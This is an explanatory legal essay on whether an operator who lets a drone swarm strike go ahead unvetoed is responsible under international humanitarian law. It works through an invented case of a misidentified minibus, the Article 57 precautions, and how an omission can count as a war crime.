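# Responsibility of an operator who lets a drone swarm engagement pass unvetoed

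## The veto window, the people involved and the questions to ask

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange data in flight and divide a task among themselves, so that one person can direct many aircraft at once. Some armed swarms wait for a human order before each strike. A swarm can instead send its operator a message, called the announcement, that names the target it is about to strike, and then strike unless the operator objects within a set number of seconds. The time between the announcement and the strike is the veto window, and a strike that goes ahead because the operator did not object in time is an unvetoed engagement.

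Some unvetoed engagements will break international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. An investigator then has to judge an operator who appears to have done nothing. During a ten-second veto window, the operator may have wanted the target destroyed, been looking elsewhere, had eleven other strikes to check, or pressed the veto button but had the signal arrive too late.

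### How the window works

Designs vary, but with a window of ten seconds the sequence would run roughly as follows.

| Time | The swarm | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | A drone's camera picks up an object, software matches it to a type of target, and the swarm assigns a drone to attack it | Has nothing to decide yet |
| 0 s | Sends the announcement, with an image, a location and a countdown | Has to notice it |
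| 0 to 10 s | The drone closes in while the countdown runs | Studies the image, checks it against whatever else is known, and vetoes or stays silent |
| 10 s | The drone strikes, unless a veto has reached it | Can no longer stop this strike |

In practice, the operator has less than ten seconds to veto a strike, because the announcement takes time to reach the console, the operator takes time to notice it, and the veto takes time to travel back to the drone. Some consoles may also have an abort-all control, which stops all of the swarm's pending strikes at once, so the operator doesn't first have to work out which target is wrong.

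The US military's directive on autonomous weapons classes weapons of this kind as "operator-supervised" systems, which operators can override but which "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the more common name, "human on the loop". When a human must approve each attack, the human is "in the loop".

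*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), ranks human control on five levels. At level 3, a program selects the target and a human must approve it. At level 4, the program selects the target and the human has a restricted time to veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded level 4 as supervision by a human who keeps the power to override the program and abort the attack. That sounds like more control than Sharkey's version, mostly because it doesn't mention a time limit.

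If the operator fails to respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a veto system carries out the strike, while an approval system holds fire and the target survives, perhaps to fire on somebody. Sharkey objects to level 4 partly because an attack that proceeds unless a human intervenes undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians. He adds that a short veto window leaves no room for doubt, since people under time pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests.

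Requiring an operator's approval doesn't guarantee thought either. Sharkey rejects level 3 too, because operators come to trust the machine's choices. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) cite a US delegation's remark that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. They also ask whether a human controls a hypothetical "Weapon B", whose operator can override it but has very little time to do so. They don't answer yes or no. They find it difficult to say when a person is actually able to use the override, and they found no specific US guidelines on how an operator should use it.

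The main reason to let a swarm attack unless an operator vetoes it is speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, waiting for a human to approve every interception can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor already destroys incoming drones without approval for each one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against attacking equipment. This exemption would not cover a swarm sent out to hunt vehicles on the ground.

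The same weapon may be set up to strike unless its operator vetoes the target, or to wait for the operator's approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US arms company. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. An investigator therefore cannot tell from marketing material what an operator's silence meant, and has to find out how the unit had set up the weapon that day. The official categories may also change, because the White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to update its directive.

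### Swarms and autonomous strikes in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented swarms in Ukraine strike only with an operator's approval. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer became known in September 2025 as the first routine use of swarming in combat. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that one officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, mostly with three drones and at most with eight. The operator sets the zone, orders strikes on targets marked in reconnaissance video and can abort, while the drones coordinate when each one bombs, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*. Pasika, from another Ukrainian firm, keeps drones circling over an area until the operator gives them targets, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. In an American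 demonstration, the operator marked five points on a tank and pressed one button, and five drones flew in unaided, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg report retold in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026). Individual pilots reportedly flew the hundred or so drones of Operation Spider's Web, one each, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), although people often mention this Ukrainian attack on Russian airbases of June 1, 2025 in discussions of swarms.

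Other strikes involved no human after launch. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts and officials told Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and that it then chose its own aim point, probably propane tanks, before crashing into a wall. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the half-dozen drones in the group had no antennas for contact with an operator and were not transmitting, so nobody could have vetoed the strike. In a separate claim that surfaced on June 10, 2026, drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from around mid-2024 in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their link near the town of Chasiv Yar and killed Russian soldiers on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones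 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones later inspected the area, and that the count came to "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

None of these accounts describes an attacking swarm that counts down to a strike and waits for a veto. The closest is a Swedish test in January 2026, reported in TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A single drone ranked the objects it found, chose an armoured vehicle and bombed it. A pilot on standby had a continuous link to the drone but never intervened. The components of a system with a veto window exist, but a case about one still has to be hypothetical.

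### The people, and an invented case

The operator holds the veto while the swarm is at work. The launch commander is the officer above the operator who decided to use the swarm and set its targets, area and veto window. The developers trained the recognition software, built the console and chose the rule by which the drones reach a single decision. The state fields the weapon and is responsible for its armed forces.

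The developers' rule for how a swarm decides to attack also determines where a human decision will sit, if there is one. According to the Lieber Institute, each drone in some swarms attacks only when its own readings pass a threshold. In others a lead drone decides and the rest follow, so if the leader mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, every follower repeats the mistake. Engineers and commanders settle this rule long before the flight. The US directive requires "appropriate care" of those who authorize the use of such weapons, those who direct it and those who operate them, so it gives neither commanders nor operators grounds to treat the matter as wholly the other's responsibility.

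In this invented case, two states are at war, and a launch commander sends thirty drones to search an area for enemy military vehicles. One operator sits at the console and has a ten-second window to veto each announced target. It takes eight seconds to review a target properly by studying the image, comparing it with the map and deciding. One announced target is a civilian minibus that the software has mistaken for a troop carrier. Nothing about the minibus makes it a lawful target. No veto reaches the drone in time, and the strike kills the passengers.

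- Variant A: the operator studies the image, recognises a civilian minibus and lets the strike pass.
- Variant B: the minibus is the only announcement on the screen, and the operator is looking at a phone.
- Variant C: twelve announcements arrive together, and the minibus is one of the twelve.
- Variant D: the radio link is so slow that no veto can reach the drone within the window. The operator vetoes anyway, or would have done so had the link worked.

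The swarm's log might look much the same in all four variants, with an announcement, a ten-second window, no veto in time and a strike. To tell the variants apart, an investigator needs evidence about the operator and the equipment, such as where the operator was looking, what else was on the screen and how long signals took to arrive. The case doesn't specify whether the console has an abort-all, which may matter a great deal in Variant C.

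### State breach, war crime and moral blame

People who hear about the minibus will probably say that somebody is responsible. They may mean any of three things, each with its own test.

They may mean that the state has broken IHL. The rules on attacks bind the state whatever weapon it uses, and the Lieber Institute stresses that this includes autonomous weapons. If the armed forces attacked the minibus without the checks the law requires, the state has committed a wrongful act and owes reparation, even if no individual is found guilty. The failure may lie with several people who each made a small mistake.

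They may instead mean that a particular person has committed a war crime, which is for a criminal court to decide and can lead to prison. The prosecution has to prove that the person's conduct fits the definition of an offence and that they had the required mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or carelessness specified for that offence. Proving a breach by the state does not prove either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, illustrates this with the Zaporizhzhia strike, whose operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that such an attack could violate the duty to verify targets, but that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, which may be absent. He is writing about drones that no one can reach. An operator with a veto sees each target announced, so a breach should be more likely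 to amount to a crime here, at least where the operator looked at the screen and had time to understand it.

Or they may mean that someone deserves moral blame, which no court decides. Blame depends on what the person knew, what they could have done and how much it was fair to expect of them under the circumstances. It seems easy to blame the operator with the phone in Variant B, though convicting that operator of a war crime may be hard. In Variant C, the state may have broken the law through the way its officers set up the mission, even though the operator did everything anyone could do in ten seconds.

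### The questions in order

An investigator would ask the questions below in roughly this order. A "no" to any of the first four can end the criminal case against the operator, but it doesn't settle state liability or moral responsibility.

1. Did the operator have a duty to stop the strike? IHL requires precautions in attack, which are the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm and call off unlawful attacks. It is not obvious how far they fall on someone who neither planned the mission nor launched it.
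2. Can silence be a crime? Most war crimes are things people do. Commission by omission means being guilty of such a crime because one failed to prevent the harm when legally bound to.
3. Did the operator have a real chance to veto? In Variant C twelve reviews of eight seconds each do not fit into ten seconds, and in Variant D the button does not work in any sense that matters.
4. What did the operator know or intend? This separates Variant A from Variant B, where the screen showed the same minibus and nobody was looking at it.
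5. What falls to superiors? The launch commander may answer for the decision to fly thirty drones with one operator and a ten-second window. There is also command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.
6. Does the operator deserve moral blame? The question is hardest when review was impossible but the operator had agreed to sit at the console, perhaps knowing that it would be.
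7. Who else has to answer? That leaves the state, the developers and the rule-makers, whose talks at the United Nations had produced a non-binding text by September 2026. If none of them can fairly be held responsible either, the minibus falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap: a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be held to account.

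## What the law of war requires of the person holding the veto

The main rules on attacks in wars between states are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty. Article 57 lists the precautions required in an attack. It doesn't mention anyone like the operator in the minibus case, whose only power is to stop a strike that a machine has already set in motion, so an investigator has to work out which of the article's duties apply to the operator.

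Some states with powerful armed forces, including the United States and Israel, never joined AP I. They are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to protect victims of war, keeps a numbered list of these rules. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) matches the list to Article 57.

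| Clause | Duty | Whom the clause names | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Nobody | 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | The same | 17 |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage | The same | 18 |
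| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive | Nobody | 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians in advance, if circumstances permit | Nobody | 20 |
| 57(3) | Among targets of similar value, pick the one that endangers civilians least | Nobody | 21 |

The launch commander decides much of this before take-off, including which weapon to use and whether to give a warning. The duties to take constant care, verify targets and cancel attacks can still matter once a target appears on the operator's screen.

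Constant care is the broadest and vaguest of these duties. It applies to military operations in general, so it covers the time when the swarm is searching and the operator's screen is empty.

Verification means checking that a target is a military objective, which is something that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A troop carrier will normally qualify, but a minibus qualifies only while the enemy is using it for military purposes. The duty is to do everything feasible, meaning whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, and ten seconds may not allow much checking. The ICRC's drafts included a stricter duty to "ensure" that targets were properly identified, but the negotiators rejected it as unrealistic (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). So the destruction of the minibus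 doesn't by itself prove a breach. The state may have complied if everyone checked as well as they could and still took it for a troop carrier.

AP I states the duty to cancel more bluntly, saying that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once the problem becomes apparent, with no mention of feasibility. The customary rule, as the ICRC words it, is to do everything feasible to cancel. An operator who vetoes over a very slow radio link, as in Variant D, has done all that the customary rule requires, and it would be odd to read the treaty as requiring more than anyone at the console could do.

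### When the operator isn't sure

Article 50 of AP I also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, when the attacker suspects that the enemy is using them. It fits the minibus awkwardly, because the operator would be unsure what the vehicle is, not how it is being used. But an operator who can't tell a minibus from a troop carrier also can't tell whether the people inside are soldiers, so the Article 50 presumption protects them.

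Outside AP I, the presumption is probably weaker. The ICRC attributes it to the treaty and states the general rule more loosely, saying that the attacker has to judge whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack.

States also disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack, and Sari collects their positions. Under the ICRC's older commentary on AP I, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many writers reject that standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Under Britain's military manual, the target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain want "reasonable certainty". The United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Israel's Supreme Court has required well-based information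 before an attacker treats a civilian as taking part in the fighting, and called the attacker's burden heavy. An operator who thinks a vehicle is slightly more likely to be a troop carrier than a minibus could let the strike pass under the Norwegian standard, but probably not under the French one.

Sari thinks the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would achieve and how much harm an error would do, so it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold. That seems right for the swarm. A rocket launcher about to fire may justify a quick decision, but a lone vehicle that a drone could follow for another minute doesn't.

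Because the strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, the presumption of civilian status can protect the minibus only if the operator vetoes when in doubt.

### Verification in several stages

Sari's main argument is that several people verify a target in a series of steps. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, staff find a possible target, build a file on it, test the quality of the intelligence and assess whether the target is lawful. A commander then approves it. Just before the strike, whoever carries it out still has to make a "positive identification", confirming that what is in front of them is the target in the file. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the same steps happen in quick succession, often within one small team.

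He divides the duty into four tasks. In the minibus case they would fall to different people and machines:

- Gathering information, which the drones' cameras mostly do.
- Assessing how reliable the information is. The recognition software attaches some level of confidence to its match, and the operator can compare the image with the map.
- Deciding the legal category. The launch commander did this before take-off, by settling on enemy military vehicles as targets.
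- "Individuation", or confirming that the particular object about to be struck belongs to that category.

The software got the last task wrong, and nobody could have done that task before launch because there was no particular vehicle to look at. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation until someone or something has identified the actual target.

How hard that is depends on the weapon. Sari compares two configurations modelled on Israeli munitions. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match a stored library, so the signal it detects is also what makes the target lawful. A weapon like the SPICE-250 searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle, using learned visual features that tend to go with those vehicles. The invented swarm works in this second way, and may mistake a minibus for a troop carrier if the two share enough features.

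The ICRC disagrees about when the legal assessment must be made. It holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon selects its targets without them, they must assess every strike that might follow when they activate it. Sari replies that nobody can classify an object before it has been found. He adds that if only humans may classify objects, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

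The ICRC answers that users can foresee enough if they tightly restrict the area, the duration and the types of target. This would not help the launch commander much, because one of the ICRC's own examples of an indiscriminate attack is a weapon set to hit troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

A veto window narrows the disagreement because it gives a human a chance to see the actual object before the strike. Sari accepts that a machine may in principle do all four tasks, if it is good enough and if involving a human would be too great a military disadvantage. But where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, he holds that the duty to do everything feasible requires involving them, other things being equal. In Variant B, the operator's job was to watch the one vehicle on the screen. Since the state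 provided a console, a countdown and an operator, it can hardly argue that a human check wasn't feasible.

So Sari's account leaves the veto holder with the last of the four tasks and part of assessing reliability. It doesn't settle whether the law requires the operator personally to do that work.

### Does the operator "decide upon" the attack?

The duty to verify targets falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The operator did not plan the attack, but it is less clear whether letting a countdown run out counts as deciding upon it.

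When states negotiated AP I, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the duty to take precautions. Switzerland entered a reservation in 1982 and withdrew it in 2005. In a roundtable talk published by the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), the speaker rejected any limit by rank and said the duty falls on those who have the authority and the practical capability to take precautions. Under Britain's manual, which Sari prefers to the Swiss and Austrian view, even "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative" can be responsible if they have any discretion in how they carry out the attack.

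Under the Sanremo speaker's test, the operator has a duty in Variants A and B and probably none in Variant D, where the capability is missing. How the British test applies is less clear. The operator doesn't choose the weapon, the target or the moment, but can decide whether the strike happens at all, which looks like a larger discretion than choosing an angle of approach.

Two points count against this. Sari, citing the IHL scholar Marco Sassòli, notes that the phrase assigns the assessments to the stage before the attack, not to individual combatants at the moment of engagement. And in a veto system the strike would go ahead even if no operator were present, so it is hard to say that an operator who doesn't veto it has decided on it.

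One way around the difficulty is to apply "decide upon" only to the launch commander and base the operator's duty on the clause about cancelling, which doesn't specify who must act. According to Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer who writes on targeting, applies the duty to suspend to those who execute an attack. Bo, a researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts the operator of an autonomous weapon among them, though she concedes that someone could distinguish monitoring an attack from executing it.

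The drafting history gives this reading some support. According to Sari, the 1973 draft dealt separately with those who launch an attack because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong or the situation might have changed since. In a swarm engagement, the operator is the person who has to be able to act on what the planners couldn't see.

Boothby's reading is the safer basis for a duty because it covers the operator without assuming that the operator chose the target. It may also be less demanding, since an operator whose only duty is to cancel might be entitled to wait until something looks wrong, whereas one with a duty to verify has to actively check the target. Which duty applies could depend largely on the unit's orders. A commander who tells the operator to check every target before letting it pass has handed over part of the decision to attack, and the duty to verify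 plausibly goes with it.

### One mission, or thirty attacks?

The duties to verify and to cancel both apply to "an attack", which AP I defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The definition does not specify when an attack starts, or where one attack ends and the next begins.

If the whole mission is a single attack on enemy vehicles in the area, the operator's lawyer could argue that the attack had military objectives, that the minibus was an error within it, and that nothing showed the attack itself to be unlawful. This argument fails if each strike is a separate attack, because the attack on the minibus then has no other objective, and the minibus is civilian.

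The ICRC takes the second view. It holds that an attack occurs each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if the weapon strikes the same object several times. In 2019, the United States told the UN expert group on these weapons that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and that activation alone might not be an attack at all (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2021).

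The broader American notion of an attack probably doesn't help the operator's lawyer, though. Sari reads the duty to verify as applying to each specific object the weapon will hit, and the treaty's wording supports this reading, since it covers "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural. Somebody therefore has to verify each target, however many strikes make up one attack.

The size of an attack matters more for proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Some states assess military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together, as when several weapons attack the radars of one air-defence system. Thirty drones attacking whatever vehicles they find would be less likely to qualify. In any case, proportionality can't excuse the strike on the minibus, because the rule applies to incidental harm from attacks on military objectives.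 It would apply if a real troop carrier had stood next to the minibus and the strike had hit both.

The operator's position also depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC dates each attack from the weapon's activation, and compares this with the rules on mines, some of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On that view, the attack on the minibus was under way before any camera had seen the vehicle, and the operator could only call the attack off. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that an attack might instead begin when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon identifies it as a possible target, or only when the weapon selects it for a strike. If the attack begins that late, the operator is acting close to its start and looks more like someone who decides upon it.

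If the swarm stops targeting the minibus after a veto but announces it again a minute later, the second announcement may signal a new attack, which presumably needs a fresh assessment, or the resumption of a suspended one, which may not. An operator would do well to treat every announcement as a new attack.

### What "becomes apparent" asks of the operator

The clause on cancelling doesn't specify to whom the problem has to become apparent, or how hard that person has to look.

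On a narrow reading, operators need only respond to what they notice. The wording supports this reading, because planners must "do everything feasible to verify", but the negotiators chose a milder phrase for the clause on cancelling.

A wider reading draws on the duty of constant care. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information until they launch an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, and that advance instructions alone are not enough. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts infer from the rules on precautions that users must supervise an autonomous weapon in some form and be able to veto an attack. Others object that this could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when weapons fight at machine speed.

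That objection is weaker for a swarm with a veto window. A state can argue that supervising a missile without a recall isn't feasible, but it has already arranged for supervision when it puts an operator in front of a countdown. The remaining question is whether the operator has to use the time. The narrow reading also gives operators a reason not to look at the screen, because what they never see can't become apparent to them. That seems an implausible result for a rule meant to protect civilians. A sensible middle course would be to ask what a reasonably attentive operator at that console would have noticed. Still, according to the ICRC's online casebook, the practical meaning of the precautions is often controversial, so a defence lawyer would have some basis for contesting that standard.

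### Who has the duty, the operator or the state?

Even on the wider reading, the duty might belong to the state alone, because the customary rules bind the parties to a conflict, which are states and armed groups. The ICRC answers that states are abstract entities that can comply only through people, so commanders and combatants have to fulfil these obligations and remain accountable for their judgements. According to Bo, lawyers still debate whether IHL applies directly to individuals, but there is a fair degree of consensus that the precautions impose duties on them, and most states' military manuals include the precautions.

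States also differ on how many people should make the legal judgements. Boulanin and colleagues describe one camp that assigns them to a single person, usually the commander, and another that spreads them along the chain of command. Critics of the second model worry that sharing responsibility this way leaves nobody fully responsible. Its defenders reply that armed forces already make decisions this way, and that it works as long as it is clear who decides what.

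When a unit has good orders, it makes little practical difference whether the operator's duty to check and veto comes from IHL itself or only through manuals and orders. The source matters much more when the orders are bad or missing. If the duty comes from IHL, an operator whose unit never mentioned checking still had to call off a strike on an obvious minibus. If it comes only through manuals and orders, that operator may have broken no duty of their own, and the failure lies with the state that fielded the swarm without proper instructions. The source matters most for states outside AP I, because the phrase about those who "plan or decide", the clearest sign that the negotiators had individuals in mind, is in that treaty. An investigator will want to see the national manual, the rules of engagement, the mission orders and the console training records before concluding anything about the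 operator.

### Why a breach isn't yet a war crime

Article 57 concerns the care people take before and during an attack. Even if the operator violated it, Bo points out that neither AP I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes violating a precaution a crime. The crimes in AP I include making civilians the object of attack and launching an indiscriminate attack, and those in the Rome Statute include directing an attack against civilians.

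Neglecting a precaution and attacking civilians can each happen without the other. If the operator in Variant B had been on the phone while the swarm destroyed a real troop carrier, somebody would have neglected a precaution, but no civilian would have died. A commander who deliberately sends a drone at a civilian minibus may have identified it correctly.

A prosecutor therefore has to connect the missing veto to one of the listed crimes. Article 86(1) of AP I may offer a way to do this because it obliges states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations of the treaty, when they result from a failure to act under a duty. The duty to cancel could be that duty.

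### The minibus in Variants A and B

In Variant A the operator recognised a civilian minibus, so its status was "apparent" on any reading of the word, and the national standards of doubt are irrelevant. If a veto could still have reached the drone at that point, the state broke the duty to cancel, because the operator was acting as part of its armed forces. The operator broke it too, unless the duty binds the state alone. These conclusions hold whether or not the operator also "decided upon" the attack.

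In Variant B the operator was looking at a phone, so nothing was apparent to them. The state's breach is still fairly easy to show, because the software had misidentified the vehicle and nobody checked it, though a human check was feasible. Whether the operator also committed a breach depends on the disputes above. If the operator had a personal duty to verify targets, or to watch with reasonable attention, not looking breached it. If the duty was only to react to what the operator noticed, and no order required a check of each target, the operator may not have broken Article 57, though superiors could still punish them for neglecting their post.

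The investigator should also look at the image that the operator ignored. Almost anyone who glanced at the screen would have recognized a minibus that filled the frame in daylight. If the minibus was only a grey smudge, seen from above at dusk, the operator could have put down the phone, studied the image for eight seconds and still taken it for a troop carrier.

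## When staying silent counts as committing a crime

A prosecutor who wants to base a war crimes charge on a missing veto has a problem, because the relevant crimes are worded as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. An operator who let a countdown run out did neither in the ordinary sense of the words.

Legal scholars have proposed two solutions to this problem. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon has already performed the act of attack, so the prosecutor doesn't need to prove an omission. Bo argues that failing to stop the attack can itself be the crime. Which argument applies depends largely on who launched the drones, which the minibus case doesn't specify. The operator may have pressed the launch control on the commander's order, or may have taken over from a colleague while the swarm was already searching.

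### Using the weapon as the act of attack

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, divides a crime of unlawful attack into an act and a circumstance that makes the act criminal. Some versions also require a harmful result. For the crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, the act is directing an attack, and the circumstance is that the object of the attack is civilian. The Elements of Crimes, a companion document that helps International Criminal Court (ICC) judges interpret the definitions of crimes, lists the two separately. Gaeta infers that "directing" can't mean "aiming at", because the circumstance would then add nothing to the act.

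On this reading, anyone who uses an autonomous weapon for a military attack performs the act, even though an algorithm finds, selects and engages the target. This is still true if the weapon fails and hits civilians. Similarly, when an ordinary missile's guidance breaks and it hits a house, nobody doubts that the crew carried out an attack, and the dispute is about what they knew or intended.

Gaeta also rejects the idea that the machine itself acted. A few writers count any movement of a robot as an act under criminal law, whether or not anyone willed it. She considers this position purely theoretical, and quotes the Italian scholar Piergallini's reply that an AI system "does not act, but it is acted upon". So the operator's lawyer would gain nothing by arguing that the drone, and no human, attacked the minibus.

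Her argument works fairly well against an operator who pressed the launch control. By "user" she means either the operator or the commander who decides to employ the weapon, so both may have performed the act. But criminal law normally requires the guilty mind to accompany the act, and at launch nobody had seen the minibus. In Variant A the operator recognises it perhaps forty minutes later but performs no further act, so the prosecutor cannot show an act accompanied by that knowledge.

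In the English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court accepted that a mere omission couldn't be an assault, so it treated driving onto the foot and staying there as one continuing act, which became criminal once the driver knew and refused to move. A prosecutor could similarly treat the swarm's attack as one continuing act from launch to strike. This is more plausible for a swarm whose operator has a veto than for a missile nobody can recall, because the operator keeps some power over the swarm throughout.

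An operator who took over the screen from a colleague is harder to hold liable this way. Gaeta notes that "launching" and "making" an attack seem to cover only the actual use of violence, while "directing" seems to include every step in deciding on it. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could therefore argue that holding the veto is one of those steps, but would still have to point to something the operator did. Merely taking over the screen is weaker evidence than extending the search area or confirming a prompt to continue the mission. Either of those acts might be enough, since it would be natural to say that the operator was then using the swarm.

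Gaeta also discusses a legal scholar, Boutin, who asks which human conduct makes a state responsible for such a weapon. Where an operator can only override the system, Boutin focuses on the officials who authorised the weapon and set its parameters, because the operator's ability to abort is limited. Gaeta disagrees with Boutin's general theory, and state responsibility has different tests from criminal guilt. But a defence lawyer could make the same point about an operator who neither launched the swarm nor set its parameters.

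### Failing to stop the attack as the crime

Bo, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that criminal cases about these weapons will more often involve someone who recklessly or negligently failed to stop one than someone who deliberately sent one to kill civilians. She therefore begins with the failure to act, using commission by omission.

The Asser Institute (2023) explains the doctrine with a drowning person whom you could easily have saved. The example works only if you also had a legal duty to save them. Many countries punish a stranger who walks past, but for a separate and lesser offence of failing to rescue. Srovin Coralli (2022), in *A Word on Criminal Omission and its Prominence in International Criminal Law*, gives Article 195 of the Spanish code as an example and contrasts it with a mother who starves her child. The mother commits homicide because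 the law had made her responsible for keeping the child alive.

Srovin Coralli draws four requirements from the cases and the literature: a legal duty to act, the ability to carry it out, harm, and a causal link between the failure to act and the harm.

Bo bases the duty to act on the precautions in attack, above all the duty to suspend an attack. She argues that these precautions are a good match for the crimes of unlawful attack because both aim to protect civilians. The ability to act comes from control over the weapon. In her 2023 article, *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she treats the ability to supervise, intervene and stop the attack as a precondition for guilt in at least some foreseeable cases. She argues that without it nobody would answer for the attack, so states should adopt a treaty obligation to keep such control. However,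 in her 2025 reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she disputes that mistakes in war will always leave a gap in accountability.

Her approach avoids the timing difficulty. The failure happens during the veto window, when the operator in Variant A is looking at the minibus, so knowledge and omission coincide. Her approach works equally well for an operator who took over the screen from someone else.

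Causation is usually the weak point of such cases. Roth (2019), in *Improper Omission*, calls it conceptually "adventurous" to show that the absence of an act caused an event, because a court has to imagine what would have happened if the person had acted. This is less of a problem with a veto window, because the engineers designed the veto to stop the strike and the log records how long signals took. A court can therefore often say with some confidence that a veto at second six would have saved the passengers. It would be less sure if the swarm tended to announce rejected targets again, or if another drone was about to target the minibus independently.

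Bo's argument can't provide a rule that treats the omission as equal to an act, so the prosecutor needs a legal system that has one.

### Where the law treats an omission as an act

At the international level, Additional Protocol I (AP I) comes closest to making silence a crime. Its *Article 86* (ICRC, 1977) requires states to repress grave breaches that "result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury, so the article can cover an unvetoed engagement. The ICRC accepts that people who let a grave breach happen can be criminally liable, and its *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* gives examples, such as unjustified delay in sending prisoners of war home. These examples don't prove much about the operator, because delay is by nature a failure to act and an attack isn't.

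Article 86 also imposes duties on states and does not itself make anyone criminally liable. Bo points out that a state's constitution determines whether its courts could apply the article without a matching national law. In practice, courts would decide most operators' cases under a national criminal code.

German law perhaps gives a prosecutor the firmest basis for charging an omission. Roth quotes section 13 of the German Criminal Code, under which a person who fails to prevent a result that forms part of an offence is liable only if the law made that person responsible for preventing it and the omission is "equivalent" to committing the offence by a positive act. Judges may reduce the sentence. Germany's separate code of international crimes refers back to the general criminal law, so section 13 also applies to war crimes. The Swiss code has a similar clause, but in the English version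 in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937), the test is whether the person who did nothing was as culpable as someone who acted. A court could find equal culpability easy to establish in Variant A and rather hard in Variant B.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, has no equivalence test. Section 2.01(3) allows liability for an omission if the definition of the offence expressly provides for it, or if "a duty to perform the omitted act is otherwise imposed by law". The second option could cover a duty created by the operator's orders, if those orders count as law. The Code is a guide to how American lawyers think about omissions, but a court would not apply it to this operator, because it is only a model and American service members usually face courts-martial under military law.

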